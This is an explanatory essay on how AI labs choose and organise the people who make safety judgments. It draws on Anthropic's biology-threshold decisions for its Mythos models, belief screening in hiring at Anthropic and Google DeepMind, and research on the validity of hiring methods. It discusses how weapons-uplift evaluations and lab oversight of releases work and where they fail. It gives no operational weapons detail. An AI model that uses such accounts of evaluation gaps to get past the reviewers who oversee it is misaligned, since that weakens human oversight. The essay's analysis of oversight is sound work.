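# How AI labs should select and organise the people who make safety judgments

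## What is safety judgment in an AI lab, and who exercises it?

Before each release, AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have to decide whether the model is safe enough to offer, and to whom. They run tests first, and they write policies in advance that tie certain results to certain precautions, but the tests often leave the question open. A safety judgment is a decision about whether an AI system or plan is acceptably safe when tests and rules do not settle the matter. A small number of people in each lab make most of these decisions, and people disagree about how to choose them. One approach is to favour people who share the organisation's beliefs about AI and its dangers. The other is to favour people who have shown good judgment, whatever they believe, and organise them so that they catch one another's errors.

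### The Mythos 5.2 biology decision

On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is available by application to organisations doing beneficial work in those fields (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed the higher of two biology thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, and it decided that the model had not.

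Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, Mythos 5.1, defines both thresholds. (A system card is the document of test results that a lab publishes with a model.) A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and deploy a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing new weapons now requires. A well-funded team could then use the model for a job that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. The definition of CB-2 includes no numerical cutoff. Anthropic already treated Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model, so the question still to be decided in November was about CB-2.

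The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main biology results from the new card. Participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario with the model's help. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model, which overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

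Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders were crediting the model with roughly a sevenfold speed-up. A reader could find that worrying, or find the 3 out of 10 reassuring. To reach a verdict from these figures, somebody had to decide three things that no test measured: how far speed makes up for bad scientific judgment, how closely a 16-hour exercise resembles a weapons programme, and whether other experts would have got more out of the model.

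Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but disliked the method. He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe", and he wants the company to state what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. That doubt has some support, because the verdicts build on each other. Anthropic had found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 over its predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 then reported that this model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. Mowshowitz calls the 5.2 results a modest improvement too. Modest gains can add up to a large one, though the feasibility scores suggest that they have not done so yet.

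A numerical threshold would not have removed the problem. Anthropic also tracks whether AI is dramatically speeding up AI research, and one of its two grounds for clearing Mythos 5.1 on that count was that it saw no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. According to Mowshowitz, shortly before the 5.2 release METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic cleared the new model on this count too, which Mowshowitz thought was wrong. Because the estimate ranged from just below a doubling to well above it, whether the threshold had been crossed depended on who interpreted the estimate.

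Anthropic used both test scores and expert opinion to assess Mythos 5.1. On two virology planning tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just over the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable, and on virology questions with images it scored 0.58, where human experts averaged 0.22. These tests concerned the lower threshold, and even there Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" cross it. For CB-2, the company relied heavily on expert opinion. It asked specialists to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

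Another exercise could be read as evidence against Anthropic's CB-2 verdict. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed defences against an engineered crop fungus, and the graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists'. Taken alone, that result suggests the model was making up for scarce expertise. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap, but noted that specialists still spotted technical trade-offs the model had not flagged, and kept its verdict "with some uncertainty".

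Outside reviewers reached the same verdict in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, but they objected that it relied on too few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with three for chemistry. They also found no sign that a third party had checked the biology assessment, and they suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human competitors had two to ten times its resources. The objection about the number of experts seems right, because when one of three raters gives the model a 0 and the other two liken it to a knowledgeable specialist, replacing one rater changes the evidence.

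Anthropic cleared Mythos 5.1 on the CB-2 threshold but still restricted access to some research biology. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, starts from such grey-area decisions and proposes extra warning levels between the thresholds, tied to how far a model has reduced particular bottlenecks. This would make each decision smaller, but someone would still have to judge whether a bottleneck had shrunk.

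### Who decides what

Job titles vary between labs, and in a small lab one person may fill several of these roles.

| Role | What they decide |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluators | Which tests to run, how to score them, and whether the model showed its full ability |
| Safety researchers | What the results imply about the model's behaviour in use, and which safeguards would hold |
| Policy and ethics staff | Which uses to forbid, where to draw thresholds, and whose interests to weigh |
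| Release committees | Whether the evidence as a whole supports a release, and on what conditions |
| Executives | Whether to release, delay or restrict, with revenue and competitors also in view |
| Outside assessors | Whether the lab's claims hold up on the evidence the lab lets them see |

A reviewer is anyone whose job is to judge the safety or soundness of other people's work, and a panel is a group of reviewers who judge the same case. Most people in the table are reviewers for at least part of their week. Executives mainly act on what reviewers tell them.

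An outside assessor can have a narrow role. METR (2026) spent ten business days testing, with five tasks, whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not assess the model's alignment (whether the model reliably does what its developers intend) or set out to verify that Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds. Anthropic made the judgment about thresholds itself. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

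Labs also need safety judgment for decisions other than release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on reviewing models before the company's own staff start using them. In a risk document on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show the redacted passages to an internal Stress-Testing Team, other technical staff and some external reviewers, and to ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

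### How reviewers go wrong

A reviewer can miss a real flaw or raise a false alarm by flagging one that isn't there. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 safety plans, 10 of which contain a serious error, and flags 12. If 7 of the flags are right, the reviewer has 3 misses and 5 false alarms. Flagging all 100 plans would avoid any misses but raise 90 false alarms, and the flags would no longer help anyone find the flawed plans.

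Anthropic has had trouble with both misses and false alarms in biology. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and that in August the company downgraded its own February assessment. A gap that long must have opened before February, so the February assessment looks like a miss. A week before that report, the company had cut the biology blocks on its Fable 5 model by about 85% because the filter was stopping too much harmless work (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Software produced those false alarms, but human reviewers face the same tradeoff. A looser standard leads to fewer false alarms and, unless the reviewer also gets better at telling cases apart, more misses.

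Subject knowledge is one way to improve safety judgment. In the Mythos 5.1 exercises, the model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and gave dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while the others carried them into their later work.

Adding reviewers helps only if they do not all miss the same flaws. Mistakes that reviewers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same flaw in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot all three share, the panel misses about 10% of flaws, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring that below 10%.

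A lab's ability to pick good reviewers depends on the validity of its selection measure, which is the correlation between that measure and later performance. Suppose a lab scores candidates in an interview, hires them all, and a year later counts how many seeded flaws (errors put into a document on purpose) each one finds. A validity of 1 means the interview scores predicted the counts perfectly, and 0 means they did no better than drawing lots. At 0.4, if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 63 of every 100 people in the top half at interview will be in the top half at finding flaws, compared with 50 if they were chosen by lot.

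### What it can mean to share a lab's beliefs

Belief screening means choosing people partly by whether they share the organisation's values, factual beliefs or view of its strategy. Screening for each of these probably affects errors differently.

Someone who shares a lab's safety values would accept real losses for them, such as a late launch or less revenue. This commitment mostly affects what reviewers do when they have a doubt. If a model does badly in testing, for example, a committed reviewer is more likely to spend another evening checking whether the model is weak or the testers used it badly, and to speak up afterwards. Commitment doesn't show reviewers where to look for flaws, so two people can both care a great deal and still overlook different things. Shared commitment is more likely to cause some extra false alarms than to make reviewers miss the same flaws.

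A reviewer's factual beliefs about how likely the dangers are and how soon they might arrive affect where the reviewer looks and how they interpret what they find. If everyone on a panel believes that new weapons are rare because making them takes hands-on laboratory skill, and that no model can supply that skill, they will all find a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 reassuring, and if they are wrong, they will all be wrong about the same case. A panel whose members all expect catastrophe within two years would have the opposite problem. Still, much expertise is shared belief. Virologists agree about most of virology because most of it is true, and a lab gains nothing from a reviewer who disputes it. A reviewer who thinks the dangers are imaginary may also not search very hard. Shared factual beliefs do the most damage on questions that are still open, such as when AI's dangers might arrive.

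Another kind of matching is agreement with the company's strategy, such as the view that the world is safer if careful companies build the most capable models before careless ones do. A reviewer who holds this view always has a reason to approve a release, because any delay helps a less careful rival. That reason may be correct, but it applies equally to every model, so it doesn't help the reviewer judge whether a particular one is flawed. It also makes reviewers more likely to side with the executives whose plans they are supposed to check. A lab could reply that someone who rejects the whole enterprise will object to everything, and that colleagues will soon stop listening. That is a fair argument against hiring only opponents, but it doesn't make agreement a qualification. Of the three kinds of matching, this one seems the most likely to make reviewers miss the same problems, though so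 far that is only an inference from how the errors would arise.

People who share a lab's concern about AI risk can still disagree with some of its judgments. Mowshowitz takes catastrophic risk from AI as seriously as Anthropic's staff do. He sided with the company on biology but disagreed with it on the pace of AI research.

### Ethics boards, peer review and red teams as stand-ins

Labs publish their safety judgments but disclose little about how often their reviewers are wrong, so most evidence on choosing reviewers has to come from other institutions.

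A research ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that must approve studies on people before they start. The risks it weighs fall mainly on volunteers who can refuse, whereas a released model can harm people who have never heard of it. In peer review, scientists judge a colleague's manuscript or grant proposal, usually for a journal or a funder. Unlike a journal, which can retract a bad paper, a lab cannot take back what a model has already taught someone. A red team is a group told to challenge an organisation's plans or conclusions from an opponent's or outsider's point of view. In intelligence work the opponent is a human adversary, while a lab is judging a machine whose abilities change every few months. AI labs also use "red teaming" more narrowly to mean trying to get harmful help out of a model, as Anthropic's chemists and biologists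 were doing.

Labs differ from all of these in how little they learn from their decisions. If Anthropic was wrong about CB-2, most likely nothing will happen for a while, just as if it had been right, because few people want to build a new pathogen and fewer have the means. A reviewer could therefore be badly calibrated for years without finding out. Lab reviewers also work for the company whose product they are judging, often hold shares in it, and work to a release date.

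The comparison holds up best for the most straightforward part of the job, which is checking other people's documents for steps that do not follow. Reviewers in a lab spend much of their time on this, and finding a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten takes much the same skill in a risk report as in a manuscript. The comparison is weaker for deciding how much risk to accept, because ethics boards can rely on regulations and decades of precedent, while a lab has a policy that it wrote itself and revised as recently as August.

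## Does screening for shared beliefs pick better safety reviewers?

At least two leading AI labs check what candidates believe before hiring them. Anthropic does this across the whole company, with an interview about values. At Google DeepMind, the team working on the most severe risks from AI does it for its own recruits, and asks more directly what they think about those risks.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind screen

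Anthropic puts every candidate through a culture interview conducted by employees it nominates. Axios reported in its August 2026 *Scoop* on these interviews that one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Interviewers also ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. A former employee told Axios that the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them, which could explain why some applicants remember a question about a stock crash and others remember a more general one about safety trade-offs that might reduce revenue.

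Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company has held culture interviews since its first day, but two former employees told Axios that these did not always include the stock question. Posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. Anthropic therefore seems to have added the question to an older interview as its shares were becoming very valuable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. The journalist Preston Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million when the company went public in November 2026.

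Anthropic used the interview for back-office and policy jobs as well as research, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). The company's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". For non-technical jobs, it asks for clarity and judgment as well as a genuine interest in the mission, so the company does not treat belief as a substitute for judgment. Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026) reports that, shortly before the share offering, Dario Amodei said cultural fit mattered as much as technical skill. He also said he preferred people with small egos who work well in teams and care about the public good.

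In a 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team said it looks for "mission alignment". By this it means accepting that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can) might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that the team has a responsibility to do something about it. Members still disagree significantly about the details and the best plan.

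Applicants to the team write one paragraph on why they would suit it and another on why they want to join. The team asks people who have not worked on extreme risks before to explain why they want to switch, because it is hard to judge motives from a CV. Candidates who pass this stage have a short screening interview, designed so that long practice won't help much, and a few of them then have about four more interviews.

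Anthropic routinely asks candidates whether they would accept a large loss for the sake of safety, which is a question about values. Google DeepMind's criterion is mostly about facts, though it also includes a duty. The Google DeepMind team also wants people who are enthusiastic about its research approach, which favours producing evidence over advocacy and focuses on future systems more than present ones. This comes closer to screening for strategy, even though members are free to disagree about the plan.

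### The case for screening

Looking for flaws is tedious, and reviewers' beliefs affect how long they think it is worth continuing. Suppose that an extra evening of checking has a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw if the plan contains one. A reviewer who thinks that one plan in 20 contains such a flaw expects to find one every 40 evenings. A reviewer who thinks it is one plan in 1,000 expects to find one every 2,000 evenings, and will reasonably stop checking. If the first estimate is right, the second reviewer will miss flaws that they had the skill to find. A check like Google DeepMind's would keep such people off a panel, but a test of skill might not, because candidates who know they are being tested will look hard whatever they believe.

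The stock question deals with a different weakness, financial self-interest. A reviewer who holds $40 million in shares has a personal reason to find a model safe, because a delay that loses the company its lead could cost that reviewer more than most people earn in a lifetime. As long as a lab pays its staff in equity, it has to rely partly on reviewers who care about something else more than their shares.

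Shared commitment might also make criticism easier to give and to hear. Google DeepMind's team writes that any member can raise an objection and colleagues will listen, and that its shared mission helps it coordinate in ways other teams find hard. The team was advertising for recruits, so it had a reason to describe itself favourably. Still, people plausibly take bad news better from a colleague who they believe wants the same outcome, and they may ignore the flaws found by a reviewer they don't trust.

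Finally, committed people may be willing to leave a company they have lost confidence in, even at a financial cost. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI after four months there. Axios reported that his equity would have vested (become his to keep) after six. In his resignation post, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other researchers, particularly at Google, have also resigned over safety, but Axios noted that they did so after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested.

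Coxon got through Anthropic's hiring process and was willing to give up a valuable stake because of safety worries, but his case can't show that the culture interview had anything to do with it. He came from OpenAI and might well have held the same views without any interview. He also still owns OpenAI equity, so he did not give up everything. Testing whether screening produces such people would require comparing how often screened and unscreened staff resign over safety when leaving is expensive, and nobody has published those numbers.

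He also resigned over a risk he foresaw rather than a flaw he had found. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead to skipped steps in oversight. His departure made that serious worry public, but it also left Anthropic with one fewer worried person inside to notice if anyone skipped steps.

### The case against screening

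Candidates can learn what to say in a culture interview. The question about the stock going to zero has been in the news since August 2026, and the answer the company would like is easy to guess. Some candidates for AI jobs spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). One applicant wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. This is a single anonymous post, and the answer may not have affected the outcome. Still, almost everyone would be unhappy to lose a fortune, and an interviewer who marks people down for admitting it will favour those who are better at hiding it. Safety reviewers have to report unwelcome facts, so this is a bad trait to select for.

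A financial commitment is better evidence than an opinion about an imaginary crash, because it is harder to fake. Ivan Vendrov, who joined Anthropic in 2022, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had. He said yes, but writes that it felt unclear whether the job offer depended on his answer. Someone who plans to give shares away still wants them to be worth a lot. And if a candidate suspects that the offer depends on saying yes, the pledge partly reflects how much they want the job.

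Vendrov writes that by November 2022, after he had joined, the company's overall approach to alignment research no longer made sense to him, because he did not see how training helpful, honest and harmless assistants would scale. But he thought his colleagues were brilliant, he found the leadership "very responsive to criticism", and he knew he tended to like his own grand theories too much. "I swallow my doubts", he writes. In December he still felt that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he could not win any of the debates about it, and he concluded that he needed to work harder and find better arguments.

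Nobody silenced him, and his remark about the leadership counts in Anthropic's favour. It also makes the problem harder to solve, because inviting criticism does little good when the doubter has already decided that everyone else is probably right. Where most colleagues share the same starting assumptions, a person who questions one assumption has to argue against all the others at once, and losing those arguments feels like evidence of being wrong, which it sometimes is. Vendrov may have been right to defer, but we can't tell from his memoir.

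Vendrov also doesn't offer it as a description of Anthropic. He held a junior role for a short time, is recalling conversations more than three years later, and says that emotionally intense moments are overrepresented. One of his scenes suggests that the early screening was loose. At lunch, someone said they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and there was an awkward pause. So Anthropic, which had about forty people when Vendrov joined, had not hired only believers, although the pause suggests that everyone knew which answer was normal.

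A company that screens for concern about safety may also end up with staff who share many other beliefs. The Washington Post, as quoted by Slashdot, spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos and described beliefs that people inside treat as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. The first is a forecast and the second a view about strategy, rather than safety values, and both make it easier to justify building quickly. One Anthropic hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that the culture interview was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. The manager was presumably joking, and one text message is weak evidence about what interviewers reward. Coxon's testimony is more useful because he shares the company's fear of AI and still thought that colleagues were sometimes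 excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

Google DeepMind's safety team has published an example of a shared outlook leading to a shared oversight. The team concentrates on future systems because it expects much of the work on current ones not to carry over. In its hiring post, it admits that this focus has probably made it late to useful work on present systems, including research inspired by the persona selection model, a theory of how an AI model gets its character. The team also says in the post that it describes its outlook partly to select people who like it. Being late to a line of research is much less serious than approving a dangerous model, but a panel that hired for the same outlook could overlook a present danger in the same way.

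### What studies of fit have found

Employers in other industries have long hired for shared values, and psychologists have measured the results, usually by studying person-organisation fit, or how well a person's values and beliefs match an organisation's. *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) combined 153 correlations from 46 sources in a meta-analysis.

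| Outcome | Samples | People | Estimated correlation with fit | Lower 95% credibility value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance, overall | 36 | 5,377 | .15 | −.09 |
| Performance of the job's own tasks | 12 | 2,195 | .10 | −.09 |
| Support for colleagues and the organisation | 9 | 1,426 | .22 | −.07 |
| Staying in the job | 8 | 2,476 | .24 | −.06 |
| Staying in the job (fit on values only) | 5 | 942 | .38 | .07 |
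| Work attitudes, such as job satisfaction | 109 | 108,328 | .31 | .07 |

A correlation of .15 is small. If a lab hired the better-fitting half of its candidates, about 55 of every 100 people hired would be in the top half for performance, compared with 50 if it had chosen at random. Even 55 is slightly too high, because Arthur and colleagues adjusted their estimates upwards for measurement error, and a real culture interview also measures fit with some error. The unadjusted average correlation of .12 gives about 54. For performance on the tasks in the job description, the adjusted correlation was .10, about the same as for years of education.

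The last column of the table shows how much the correlation varies between workplaces. It is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which shows how precisely researchers have estimated the average. For job performance, the confidence interval ran from .08 to .17, so the average is very probably above zero. The credibility value of −.09 means that the true correlation should be higher than −.09 in 95% of settings. Since that range includes zero, an employer can't assume that fit predicts performance in its own workplace. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, people who fit better perform a little worse in roughly one setting in six. The correlation varied a bit less in studies that measured performance some time after measuring fit. Their credibility value was just above zero, at .02, but their average correlation was only .12.

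Much of the small effect on performance comes from how people feel about their jobs. When Arthur and colleagues included job satisfaction, commitment to the organisation and intention to leave in the same analysis, the link between fit and performance fell from .15 to .06, and the link between fit and staying fell from .24 to .12. This suggests that people who match an organisation like working there, and that people who like their work do it slightly better and leave less often. A lab could get some of that benefit by making the job more pleasant, without asking what anyone believes. It's also hard to see why job satisfaction would make a reviewer better at spotting a wrong number in a risk report.

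Defenders of screening can reasonably argue that these figures understate the link between fit and performance, because every performance study in the meta-analysis measured people who already had the job. Those who would have fitted worst had mostly not applied, not been offered the job or already left, and a correlation tends to shrink when extreme cases are missing. Arthur and colleagues accept that this may have made their estimate too low. But they also found some evidence against it, because the link between fit and attitudes was stronger among existing employees (.44) than among applicants (.37).

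But the meta-analysis is weak evidence against a minimum requirement that excludes people who think AI can't be dangerous. A safety reviewer with that view would think their job had no real purpose, and few people in ordinary workplaces think that about theirs. The meta-analysis does count against ranking the remaining candidates by how strongly they believe AI can be dangerous, because the studies covered differences of that kind and found that fit made little difference to performance.

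*Consequences of Individuals’ Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) analysed 172 studies containing 836 results, and nearly all of its credibility intervals excluded zero. Its conclusion looks more favourable than that of Arthur and colleagues, but it covered fit with the job, work group and supervisor as well as the organisation, and its outcomes included job offers, attitudes and stress. Arthur and colleagues also found that fit predicted attitudes across workplaces, so the two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to. A lab that wants accurate reviewers should give more weight to the narrower result on organisational fit and job performance.

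Kristof-Brown and colleagues treat having the abilities a job requires as part of person-job fit, which they expected to matter more for performance than similarity to the organisation. A lab could argue that taking AI risk seriously is a requirement of this kind. That seems right for the minimal belief that a model might be dangerous. The argument is weaker for the belief that AGI will arrive soon, and it fails for the belief that careful companies should build AGI first, since a reviewer can check a safety plan without believing that.

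They also distinguish supplementary fit, which means resembling the people already there, from complementary fit, which means filling a gap. A chemist who joins a panel of biologists is a complementary fit. An interviewer who asks whether a candidate shares the company's mission is looking for supplementary fit. That may be reasonable for the mission, but on most other matters a review panel gains more from somebody who knows or notices what the others don't.

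None of these studies measured whether anybody detected a safety error. The research that Arthur and colleagues combined covered accountants, warehouse workers, restaurant staff and call-centre employees, and usually measured performance by someone else's rating. Ratings are an awkward measure for a safety reviewer, whose best work may be telling a manager to delay a launch. If managers mark down reviewers who do this and favour those who share their outlook, ratings will make fit look more useful than it is.

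American employment law gives labs a reason to collect better evidence. Arthur and colleagues note that an employer who uses fit to choose between candidates is using it as a test, which must meet the same standards as any other test. Under the rules in 2006, if a test disadvantaged a protected group, the employer had to show that scores were related to an accepted outcome. Accepted outcomes included performance, length of service and error rate, but not job satisfaction or commitment. So an employer could not defend a fit test by showing that it selected happier staff, even though fit predicts attitudes most dependably. Hardly anyone had studied whether fit tests disadvantage particular groups. Arthur and colleagues advise employers to be cautious about using fit until they have tested it in their own workplace. A lab could do that by comparing culture interview scores with the number of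 seeded flaws that people later find.

### How an organisation's staff come to think alike

Arthur and colleagues found that people whose values match their organisation's are more likely to stay, and that this match predicted staying (.38) better than it predicted performance (.14). A lab benefits when a reviewer stays long enough to see several generations of models and remembers what went wrong with earlier ones. But over the years, this pattern also changes the mix of people who remain, as the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described in 1987 in his attraction-selection-attrition theory.

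Selection for shared beliefs starts before the interview, because people apply to organisations whose values and interests resemble their own. Anthropic seems to be a clear example. Fore reports that Dario Amodei has written that many of its recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain their reason to the companies they turned down.

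The organisation then selects from its applicants, and tends to choose the ones most like its existing staff, even in ways that can have little to do with the job. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite law firms, investment banks and consulting firms, and observed recruitment from the inside. She found that the employers wanted competent candidates, but also people who resembled them in their hobbies, experiences and self-presentation, and that this resemblance often mattered more than how productive a candidate was likely to be.

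Nobody has done such a study inside an AI lab, but the same mistake could happen when a nominated employee judges a candidate's character using questions that the company only suggests. An interviewer who has spent years reading about AI risk may see commitment in a candidate who uses familiar vocabulary and miss it in a nuclear engineer or epidemiologist who describes the same concern in other words.

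Attrition then makes the staff more alike, because people whose values don't match the organisation's tend to leave, by choice or otherwise. Coxon left after four months, and Vendrov no longer works at Anthropic either. Those who stay may also come to share the organisation's views, since organisations teach newcomers what to think as well as what to do. The Washington Post's article reports that Amodei leads Anthropic's staff by writing essays and long memos and by speaking to the whole company twice a month.

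Each of these steps can have a mild effect, but the effects multiply and can be large together. Suppose half of all qualified people agree with a lab's strategy, and they are twice as likely to apply as those who disagree. They then make up 67% of applicants. If interviewers are 1.5 times as likely to hire them, they make up 75% of new staff. If 10% of them leave each year, compared with 20% of those who disagree, they make up 81% of those who remain after three years. Most of the shift in this example comes from who applies and who leaves, rather than from the interviewers' fairly modest preference. A lab could therefore end up with reviewers who nearly all agree with its strategy even if it never asked a candidate about strategy.

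This limits what a culture interview can add. If most applicants to a safety team already worry about AI, asking whether they do will turn few of them away, and the interviewer will be left choosing between slight variations of the same opinion. There is more need for a question about accepting losses than there used to be. When Vendrov joined Anthropic, it had about forty people in rather cramped offices. Now that an average stake is worth tens of millions of dollars, the company must attract many people who would be just as happy to get rich somewhere else. But that money also pays for coaching that helps candidates answer the question.

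## Which selection methods identify people with good judgment?

Fit with an organisation predicts job performance only weakly, so a lab needs other ways of choosing people. Psychologists have studied selection methods for decades, usually by comparing candidates' scores with later ratings from their supervisors. The standard reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which treated tests of general cognitive ability as the main basis for hiring. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues recalculated how well each method predicts performance, and most of the estimates fell.

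### How well common methods predict performance

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores the answers on a scale fixed in advance. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. In a work sample, the candidate does a realistic piece of the job. In a situational judgment test, the candidate is given a description of a problem at work and says how to respond. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new validity estimates side by side.

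| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Validity exceeded in 90% of settings | Top-half performers per 100 hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | 64 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 | 63 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 | 61 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 | 60 |
| Situational judgment test (knowledge) | none | .26 | .13 | 58 |
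| Conscientiousness (personality test) | .31 | .21 | .02 | 57 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 | 56 |

The last column assumes that the employer hires the better-scoring half of candidates and that scores follow a bell curve. Choosing at random would give 50, and choosing by fit with the organisation would give about 55.

On these figures, structured interviews have more than twice the validity of unstructured ones. Anthropic's partly scripted culture interview probably falls somewhere between the two. Years of experience, which recruiters can read off a CV, had a validity of only .07. Openness to experience, a personality trait that might seem to help with judgment, had a validity of .06.

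Newer studies have mostly found even lower validities. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, used only studies from this century and put the validity of ability tests at .22. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 people by Wingate, Bourdage and Steel found that interviews explain about 9% of the differences in performance, which corresponds to a correlation of .30. Structured interviews also did poorly. An employer that relies on any one of these methods will make many mistakes.

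### Why the estimates fell, and who disagrees

Suppose a lab gives 200 applicants a reasoning test and hires the 20 best scorers. Their scores will be so similar that they can't explain much of the difference between good and bad performers a year later. The correlation between test scores and job performance will look low even if the test separated those 20 very well from the other 180. Psychologists call this range restriction, and they correct for it by estimating what the correlation would be among all the applicants.

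The size of the correction depends on how much more widely applicants' scores vary than employees' scores. If the correlation among employees is .25 and applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely, the standard formula for the simplest case raises it to .36. If they are spread only 1.06 times as widely, it rises to .26. Both ratios come from studies of the same US government aptitude test. Hunter had no scores for applicants, so in 1983 he pooled employees from many jobs and got roughly 1.5. Sackett, Berry and colleagues applied the same method, with a small adjustment, to a newer sample of about 38,000 people and got 1.06 (*A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, 2023).

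Sackett and colleagues also objected that, in earlier meta-analyses, researchers had taken the correction from the minority of studies in which the employer had hired on the test itself, and applied it to all the others. In about 80% of validity studies, researchers test existing employees whom the employer chose in some other way, and their scores usually still vary a lot.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, answered that employers may well choose people on something very close to the test. They think a correlation as high as .90 between the two is plausible, and they note that many employers hire 30% of applicants or fewer. Under those conditions, employees' test scores would vary noticeably less than applicants' scores even if no employer had used the test. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill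 cognitive ability*, similarly argues that employers look for people who reason and learn well even when they don't use a test, so everyone in a demanding job has already passed a rough selection for ability.

In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues replied that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information is available, but it usually isn't. They had also found that different selection methods generally correlate at .50 or less, while range restriction needs a correlation of about .70 to have a large effect. Their reply to the commentaries cites a 1984 meta-analysis of ability tests in support. The average uncorrected validity was .34 among existing employees and .30 among applicants when the employer ignored the scores, but .26 when the employer had used the scores to hire. Range restriction therefore seems to be worst where the employer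 used the test to hire.

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the new ranking compares corrected values with uncorrected ones. They add that it mixes methods, such as interviews, with traits, such as cognitive ability, although an interview can itself measure ability. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, defend both choices. Sackett's side seems right that a correction from one kind of study shouldn't be applied wholesale to another. But Bobko's objections are a good reason to ignore small gaps in the ranking, such as the one between .33 and .31.

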